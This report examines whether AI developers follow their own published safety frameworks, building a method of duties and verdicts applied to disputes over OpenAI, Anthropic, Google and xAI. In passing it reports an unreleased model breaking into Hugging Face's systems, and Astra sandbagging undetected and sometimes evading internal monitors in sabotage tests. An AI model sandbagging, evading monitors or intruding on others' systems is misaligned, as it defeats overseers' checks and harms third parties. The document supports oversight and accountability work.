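# Do AI companies follow their own safety frameworks? The record and how to judge compliance

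## What safety frameworks promise and who has published them

A safety framework is a document setting out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

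### The if-then structure

The basic promise in most frameworks is that if a model can do some specified dangerous thing, the company will put protections in place before going further, or it will stop. Four terms largely define this promise.

- A **capability threshold** is the level of dangerous ability that sets off the promise. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a model that gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them.
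- An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can or tends to do, which the company runs to decide whether the model has reached a threshold.
- **Elicitation** is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless.
- A **safeguard** is a measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on harmful requests, monitoring of users, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who steals them can run it without the filters).

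A hypothetical developer is training a model, Heron, under OpenAI's April 2025 rules. Partway through training, the developer's testers give Heron a series of biology problems. They let it use search tools and try each problem many times. They test a version that has not yet learned to refuse, because a refusal wouldn't show what the model knows. Heron's answers are about as good as a good textbook's. It has not reached any threshold, so training continues.

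A few months later, the finished model gives a tester with basic scientific training real help with a known biological threat. That puts Heron at the High level, so two requirements now apply. The developer must have High-standard security controls while it is still developing the model, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. The biology rules do not require those misuse safeguards for **internal deployment**, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release.

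If Heron had crossed the High threshold for cybersecurity instead, the developer would also need safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its makers' intentions) before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasons that an autonomous model that can evade the company's monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

The developer builds its filters, tests them, and passes the evidence to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision, so the company is judging its own safeguards. Heron then goes on sale with a **system card**, the safety report a developer publishes with a model (some companies call it a model card). The system card is often an outsider's main evidence of what the testers did.

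The level above High is "Critical". In biology, a model would reach it if, for instance, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. At this level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the rule could allow development to resume once the company has written the standard down, although OpenAI separately promises to have sufficient safeguards in place during development.

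OpenAI has since described more checkpoints. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated computing environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

### How firmly the "then" binds

Heron's path is about as clear as these documents get. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same basic structure but more steps. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and below each one it sets an "alert threshold", meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the level and form a response plan. If the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, that plan may include moving the alert threshold.

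Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, but it may decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. In judging whether a release is safe enough, it may also consider how weakly rivals have protected comparable models. There are sensible reasons for this, since releasing another model with safeguards adds little danger if an equally capable one is already public without them. But this flexibility also makes the promise harder to break and harder for an outsider to check.

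Anthropic has moved further from the simple if-then form. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a recognisable if-then rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete.

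The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps thresholds but divides the measures tied to them into two columns, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic declines to promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that pausing alone could give the lead to less careful developers. It does commit to delaying development as needed in some circumstances, such as when it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

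Many of the firmer commitments now concern reporting and procedure. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, whereas a system card accompanies a particular release. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements as public goals, which the company expressly declines to call hard commitments.

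### Who has published one

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

The companies have revised all of these frameworks. Anthropic's change log lists nine versions, the latest effective from 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind lists four, the latest from 17 April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

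The table lists the dangers each framework covers. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind rows are based on the 2026 texts of those companies' frameworks, and the others are based on METR's December 2025 list.

| Company | Framework | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
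| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattack; loss of control |
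| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattack; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse |
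| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattack |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as insecure code |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattack; weapons; persuasion; large-scale discrimination |

The contents of these documents vary. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven addressed full elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do during testing. This is a weakness because the other commitments depend on tests revealing the model's capabilities.

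METR's count records whether a framework includes an element, not how firmly the company commits to it. For example, it counts both Meta and xAI as having thresholds. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The count also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

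Some companies now have more than one relevant document. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new framework's contents list includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three categories in the table. Anthropic likewise handles California's statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

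### The voluntary promises behind the frameworks

Two sets of public commitments underlie the company documents. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Finally, they promised to publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems.

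The promise to publish reports is an early source of the duty to issue system cards. The White House list has no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release, so a company that tested a model, found it dangerous, reported this and released it anyway would not clearly have broken its word.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and assign responsibility within the company. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments,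 with exceptions for security and commercial secrets.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they were mostly pledging to continue an existing practice. Most of the other signatories made the pledge before they had published a framework.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework may be breaking the law.

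### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about safety frameworks often conflate three questions: whether the framework is strict enough, whether the company followed it, and whether the outcome was safe. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A lax framework is easy to follow. If it says only that the company may consider certain measures, the company can do nothing and still comply, and the right criticism is that the framework itself is too weak.

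A company can also fail to follow its framework without doing visible harm. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted several shortfalls during its first year under the framework. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case, which may well be right, but the evaluations were still late.

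A company can follow its safety framework and still have a bad outcome. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was plainly unsafe, but whether OpenAI also violated its framework depends on what the framework required for internal testing at the time and whether the company did it.

Judging compliance means asking only whether a company did what it wrote in its framework. The unit of judgement is the **duty**, a single checkable framework requirement that specifies who must do what, on what trigger and by when. A **breach** is a failure to do what a duty in force at the time required. Companies accused of a breach often reply that the duty never applied. If the text is unchanged and the reply depends on how it is read, that is a **reinterpretation**. If the company has changed or removed the duty, that is a **revision**,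 and the date of the change matters a good deal. A duty is **unverifiable** if public evidence doesn't show whether the company kept or broke it.

Outsiders often encounter that last category because much of the evidence is internal to the companies. The obvious remedy is a **compliance review**, in which an outside party with access to internal evidence examines whether a company followed its framework. Anthropic promises to commission one roughly every year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

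## Turning a framework into a list of duties that can be checked

Much of a safety framework consists of explanations, hopes and descriptions of current practice, with the promises scattered among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve frameworks, found many elements missing or under-specified. Anyone who wants to judge compliance therefore has to identify the promises and write down what would count as keeping each one. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and both disputes depend heavily on the exact wording of those rules.

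### Finding the version in force

The checker starts from the date of an event, such as a model's release, and finds the text that applied on that day, since the verdict can depend on the version. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between rounds of evaluations, and version 2.0 extended it to six months in October 2024. A four-month gap could therefore be late in early 2024 but on time in 2025. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations rather than more thorough ones.

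Change logs help, but they can lag behind the rules. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes, so the public version may be out of date for up to a month.

Dated copies of the documents themselves are the best protection. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded a change to OpenAI's governance framework on 10 July 2026 and withdrew the entry on 8 October. Its *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the service's two copies contained the same text and differed only in page elements such as titles and navigation links.

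Press summaries can also mislead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists harmful persuasion among the dangers in the Preparedness Framework, but persuasion isn't one of the three categories in the April 2025 version. The list probably came from an earlier version.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework adds to the confusion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewrite came after the company's Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement changed no duty, and the April 2025 text applies to everything OpenAI did before a replacement took effect.

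### Deciding which document binds the company

Titles are a poor guide here, since Microsoft also has a "Frontier Governance Framework", dated February 2026. A harder problem is that one company may have several documents that bind it in different ways. It may have publicly promised to follow one, while the law requires it to follow another that it wrote.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and leaves additional legal requirements out of it so that the policy stays focused on its most central measures. It presents a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the account that California's Senate Bill 53 requires of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic released the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law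 Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic would respond to a safety incident.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the Midas Project's objection to this arrangement. She argues that the detailed commitments are in the document without legal force, and that the legally binding document is vague and attaches no binding safeguards to the risk levels it defines. She writes that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

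Anthropic confirms that the policy is voluntary. Gallagher's judgement that the compliance framework is thin needs some qualification. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks, for which the current Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds. The contrast between the two documents was also sharper in December 2025 than it is now, because Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause from the voluntary policy two months later. But her main point holds for anyone checking compliance. If Anthropic went eight months without publishing a Risk Report, it would break a public commitment, but it would break California law only if the compliance framework or the law itself contained a matching duty.

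OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. It names the governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, as its framework under California law, whereas the Preparedness Framework includes practices that OpenAI says go beyond what the law demands. The two texts differ in several ways that affect a list of duties:

- The governance framework covers smaller disasters. It counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm.
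- It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, as noted earlier.
- It is looser about what follows from a finding. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the governance framework, OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it sets no explicit rule for halting development and ties no particular safeguard to any level of risk.

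The safer reading is that the law doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI names only the governance framework for the law's purposes. Someone could argue that it does, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. OpenAI also has a third document, its Safety and Security Framework under the EU code of practice. The governance framework is only a "publicly available summary" of that document, so an outsider can check OpenAI against the summary but not against the full framework.

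The date also affects which document OpenAI is judged against. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. That dispute was about the Preparedness Framework because the governance framework did not exist yet. By September the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking the same law, this time based on the governance framework.

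A workable rule is to record each duty under the document that contains it and note whether a law backs that document. A company accused of breaching one framework can't answer simply by showing that it followed another, unless the first allows the substitution. Blog posts should also be kept separate from frameworks. For example, OpenAI's November 2026 post about its review process is good evidence of what the company says it does, but not one of its frameworks.

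### Writing down each duty

For every duty, the checker records what triggers it, who must act and by when, what evidence the public should expect to see, and what wording would let the company avoid it. Sentences that look firm often turn out to be hard to check.

One clause in Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The actor, the deadline and the evidence are clear, but the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches a conclusion in private. If no analysis appears, an outsider can't tell whether no such model exists, Anthropic hasn't yet reached that conclusion, or it has missed the deadline.

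In another clause, Anthropic promises that when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. Anthropic could therefore drop a safeguard and still meet this duty if it reported the change. The clause adds only that the company "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. The disclosure is the part an outsider can check.

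A clause's verb also matters, though less than one might expect. The table compares clauses from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's governance framework, and OpenAI's November 2026 post.

| What the company writes | Wording | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | "will" | The publication dates |
| Anthropic discloses each redaction in the public version | "will" | Whether the report marks redactions, but not whether it marks all of them |
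| Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | "will" | Nothing, unless employees speak |
| Anthropic minimises redactions | "will aim to" | Very little without seeing the unredacted report |
| Anthropic gives public notice of a confirmed failure to comply that involves a material safety risk | "may" | Nothing, because silence is also allowed |
| OpenAI completes an assessment of its governance framework at least every 12 months | "will" | Little, because OpenAI does not promise to publish the assessment |
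| OpenAI reviews its safety determinations with its Safety Advisory Group | "may be reviewed" | Nothing, because skipping the review is also allowed |

"Will" creates a duty, but the public can check it only if compliance produces public evidence. Anthropic's promise about 200 employees is as precise as its promise about publication dates, but the evidence for it stays inside the company. "Aim to" creates a duty to try, so showing a breach would require proof that Anthropic didn't try. "May" gives the company permission and creates no duty. An outsider could reasonably complain that Anthropic ought to disclose confirmed failures, but that would be a criticism of the policy, not evidence of a breach.

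Many of the central sentences in OpenAI's governance framework are in the present tense, so they could be either promises or descriptions of habits. For example, OpenAI writes that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and that it publishes details of its assessments. It makes more sense to treat these sentences as duties, because OpenAI offers the document as the framework that California law requires it to have and follow. If they were only descriptions, the framework would contain little for OpenAI to follow.

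### The verdicts

Once the duty is on paper, the checker compares it with the evidence and chooses one of seven verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did all that the duty required, on time | Anthropic promises to log changes to its policy, and its July 2026 log lists five |
| Kept late | The company did all of it, but after the deadline | Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late |
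| Partly kept | The company did some of it | Anthropic ran required evaluations, but some lacked basic elicitation |
| Breached | The duty applied and the company did not do what it required | A developer promises a test before release and never runs it |
| Avoided by reinterpretation | The company says that the unchanged text did not require the action | OpenAI says that a safeguard rule did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex |
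| Removed by revision | The company changed the text so that the duty no longer applies | Anthropic no longer has to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff |
| Unverifiable | Public evidence does not settle whether the company kept the duty | Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees |

Strictly speaking, missing a deadline is a breach, but a separate verdict for late work distinguishes a three-day delay from a test that was never run. That verdict should not apply when the commitment's purpose depended on its timing. If a company promises to run a safety test before a release but runs it a month afterwards, the test is of little use as a check on that release, so the delay counts as a breach.

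"Avoided by reinterpretation" means that the company's defence depends on a contested reading, which may still be correct. If the words plainly rule that reading out, the verdict is a breach. Anthropic has its own Responsible Scaling Officer interpret its policy, so a company's reading may deserve an independent check even if it is sincere.

A company's compliance is judged against the wording in force when the duty fell due. If the company changed the text before then, it did not breach the old wording, whatever one thinks of the change, but a later change does not excuse a missed duty. A verdict of "unverifiable" means that the available evidence does not show whether the company complied, and new evidence can change that verdict.

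Gallagher uses a simpler scheme, sorting the Midas Project's cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. These groups roughly match reinterpretation, breach and revision. Because the scheme covers only failures, it has no category for duties that a company kept or that nobody outside the company can check. The label "evading" also implies that the company's reading of its rules was a dodge, which is the question in dispute.

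Several of Gallagher's cases would be classified differently under the seven verdicts. She lists xAI as ignoring its rules because it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on a test of dishonesty, well above its own limit of 50%. But xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, which makes the case a reinterpretation unless the framework's text rules out that excuse. In the same group, she also mentions that xAI published its fuller framework six months after its deadline, which would count as a commitment kept late.

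Her case against Google concerns the release of an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of an earlier model applied, which is a claim about how to read the duty. It later said it had run additional safety evaluations, which an outsider can't verify from the company's statement alone.

Anthropic's case, which Gallagher classifies as changing the rules, also has two parts. Dropping the commitment to pause was a revision. Anthropic also published a separate document for California, which changed no existing text and so fits none of the seven verdicts. It matters because it determines which of Anthropic's promises the law covers.

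### A worked example: the missing risk tiers

On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. By her account, OpenAI's governance framework requires it to assess each new model in four categories and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards mentioned a tier. The table applies the method above to this allegation.

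| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text in force | OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, before all three releases |
| Legal status | OpenAI's named framework under California law |
| Actor | OpenAI OpCo LLC, for covered models in the United States |
| Trigger | Deployment of a covered model |
| Duty to assess | Test for signs that the model has reached a new tier, and review the tiers for each risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk |
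| Duty to publish | Give "details of these assessments" |
| Deadline | Testing before deployment; details at launch |
| Expected public evidence | System cards "or other reporting" |
| Escape clauses | OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable"; loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement |
| Allegation | None of the three system cards gives a tier in any category |
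| OpenAI's reply | It is confident that it complies with the law, and the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation |
| Later changes | The Astra card's log has six entries from 9 to 29 September, none mentioning tiers |
| Verdict: assigning tiers | Unverifiable |
| Verdict: publishing tiers | The framework contains no explicit duty to do so |
| Verdict: publishing details | Kept for Astra's cyber risks; disputed for loss of control |

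The framework's wording is weaker than Forlini's description. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it has not promised to give every model a tier in every category. The framework has tables of tiers for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned a tier in that category. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Forlini also writes that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the tables contain only descriptions and examples of what models at each tier can do.

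The Midas Project still has a reasonable argument. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and it promises to publish details of its assessments. If a tier is the main result of an assessment, a card without it omits the detail readers most need.

But Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that California lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them. On that principle, critics have to hold OpenAI to the wording of its own rules, which use the word "details".

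For cybersecurity, the missing number makes little practical difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the Critical level under the Preparedness Framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, and it doesn't need step-by-step human direction to do so. Tier 3 in the governance framework describes almost the same ability. According to Help Net Security's summary, a model can also reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out sophisticated attacks with little or no human guidance, and Tier 3 has a matching alternative. A reader can fairly conclude that Astra belongs in Tier 3. Biology would work the same way, because Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels.

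Loss of control is harder to check. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk, which is largely right, although the framework's category for AI self-improvement partly overlaps with it. The Astra card does contain relevant evidence. In adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

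To reach Tier 2 for loss of control, a model must match an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. Only OpenAI can judge whether evading some monitors some of the time is reliable enough, and it hasn't published a judgement. The card therefore gives details relevant to loss of control but no conclusion about whether they amount to reliable evasion. Whether that satisfies the duty depends on how strictly the word "details" is read.

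OpenAI told Fortune that the governance framework explains how its existing practices fit specific regulations. That may be why its cards use the Preparedness Framework's levels, but OpenAI did not say whether it had assigned tiers internally or why it had left them out of the cards.

The answer may be in a Safety and Security Model Report, where OpenAI says it records the results of its assessments. OpenAI equates this report with the "transparency report" in California's law. The law has its own rules on publishing those reports, so the Midas Project may have a stronger case under the statute than under the framework's wording. A Model Report that listed Astra's tiers would show that OpenAI had assigned them. If the report also predated the release, that verdict would change from unverifiable to kept.

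## Checking deadlines for frameworks, evaluations and reports

Companies and their critics often disagree about when the time limit began or what would have counted as meeting the deadline. A checker has to settle both points before working out whether a document was late.

### Dating a duty

The starting point of a deadline can be easier to miss than its length. For example, one of Anthropic's goals was to keep the public version of Claude's Constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave, in step with the version it uses internally. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the updated text. Both wordings appear in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed or changed.

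Suppose Anthropic rewrites the constitution internally on 1 March and deploys a model trained on it on 1 July. The public version is due on 30 May under the first wording and on 29 September under the second. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it is reasonable because a draft affects few people until a model trained on it is deployed. But a checker who had noted only "90 days" and counted from the internal rewrite would get the new deadline wrong by four months.

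The listed completion date can also be misleading. Anthropic aimed to complete an internal report on its data retention policies by 1 April 2026. According to the fuller entry in the archive, it finished the report on 29 March, three days early. The status above that entry gives the completion date as 5 May, which would be 34 days late, but that was the day Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal and took the item off its list.

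An archived copy shows that a text was public by the day someone captured it, though the text may have appeared much earlier. If two copies differ, the company changed the text sometime between the two captures. The tracking service ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's policy page on 11 July 2026 and recorded a hash of the text, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. According to ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), the service captured a newer version on 21 October but had not checked the same passage against it. The record is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic was publishing in July, but it doesn't show whether the passage was still there in late October. The commentary above the quoted passage is less trustworthy because a language model wrote it and nobody at the service read it.

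Change logs usually give exact dates, but the company being assessed writes them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic's version history did not highlight a change to one of the company's earliest promises. The outlet later clarified that a redline (a marked-up comparison of two versions) linked from the same page did discuss the change, so it is worth checking the redlines as well as the change log.

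METR's *Published company policies* is a useful independent cross-check. It dates the versions of Anthropic's safety framework by month, which confirms their order but is too imprecise for a deadline measured in days. A document can also have separate internal and public dates. For example, Anthropic gave its staff an updated policy on reporting non-compliance in February 2026 and published it on 24 March.

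### The Seoul deadline

The UK government (2024) said the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due "ahead of" the next summit, and The Midas Project (2025) treated that summit's opening day, 10 February 2025, as the deadline.

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. The count combines lateness with content, so it could include a company that published a thin framework on time as well as one that published nothing.

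An early-2025 copy of METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists eleven frameworks. One belongs to Magic, which signed later, so ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, counting xAI's draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and METR did not count Samsung's framework for on-device AI.

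Both counts come to ten, but they measure different things. At least four companies, including Meta and xAI, must have published a framework that still fell short in the Midas Project's judgement. The six that METR left out are clearer failures, because they can be identified without judging a framework's quality. An archived copy of the index from December 2025 still lists no framework for those six, and the only one METR had added was Nvidia's.

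Nvidia is a slightly different case because it joined the commitments only three days before the deadline, on 7 February 2025, together with Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). It would be harsh to call a company late for not writing a safety framework in three days. The short notice doesn't excuse a delay of ten months, though, and in December MiniMax and 01.AI still had nothing on METR's list.

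xAI published a draft framework in time for the summit, which was the Seoul deadline, and said it would release a revised version within three months, by around 10 May 2025. It released the fuller framework in August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul deadline. Both figures are correct, so a critic who cites one should say which deadline it refers to.

A harsher verdict than "kept late" is defensible, because xAI released Grok 4, a major new model, in July, a month before it finished the framework that was supposed to guide such releases. However, xAI had a draft in the meantime and had not promised to hold back models until the final text was ready.

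### Anthropic's late evaluations

Anthropic itself reported the best-documented missed deadline for evaluations. In its October 2024 review, the company listed four places where it had not fully followed the letter of its policy.

- It finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy. Anthropic thought the new tasks were a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. But one reading of the policy required it to update the text as well, and it hadn't.
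- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic gave two examples, taking the best of several attempts and prompting the model to reason step by step.
- Its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy required.

Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests also had to include a safety margin, so that they gave a warning while a model would still need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability.

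A model that only just avoids the alarm has at most one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. If the developer then scales it up fourfold before the next test, it reaches at most two thirds of that amount, so the test still comes in time.

If the tests really give only a threefold margin, the same model starts at one third of the danger point, and a fourfold increase takes it to four thirds. It would pass the danger point before its next test, even though the developer had run every evaluation on schedule.

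The missing buffer could have defeated the purpose of the schedule, but a three-day delay, about 3% of the interval, probably could not. The delay mattered least of the four shortfalls, yet it was the only one a calendar could reveal, so a checker who ranked problems by days overdue would put it first.

Anthropic defended the missing buffer by saying that existing techniques could not produce confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is a fair account of the science in 2024, but it also means that Anthropic had written a requirement it didn't know how to meet and was relying on an assumption of smooth progress for much of the protection the buffer was supposed to provide.

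As in the earlier table, the late round counts as kept late and the weak elicitation as partly kept. In the domain without a designed buffer, Anthropic committed a breach because it did not do what the text required, though it reported this candidly. The verdict on the autonomy tasks depends on how one reads the policy, and Anthropic reported itself under the stricter reading.

In its account, Anthropic did not give the date the evaluations were due or the date it finished them, so an outsider could hardly have caught the delay. Anthropic later extended the interval between evaluations to six months, which could leave a model untested for far longer than a three-day delay would, but only the delay counts against compliance.

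### System cards and Risk Reports

Two disputes from spring 2025 concern a late model card and a missing system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March without a model card and published one about three weeks later. It said that the March version was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. It said that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model.

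Google accepted that it had to publish a card but disputed when it was due, while OpenAI denied that it had to publish one.

A fair verdict is that Google kept its commitment to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but three weeks late. The White House pledge applied to any significant public release, and the public could already use the model in March. The "experimental" label didn't change what the model could do for them. Until the card came out in April, users and outside researchers had no safety report to read. Google's defence depends on counting from general availability, which would make the card early.

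OpenAI's defence is at least plausible. The White House pledge covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier, and it gave GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4, so it was covered if the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level. But "frontier" more naturally means one that moves as models improve, and on that reading GPT-4.1 was probably outside the pledge, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. This is still a case of avoidance by reinterpretation, and OpenAI's reading would allow a company to release a widely used model without a safety report as long as a more powerful one already exists.

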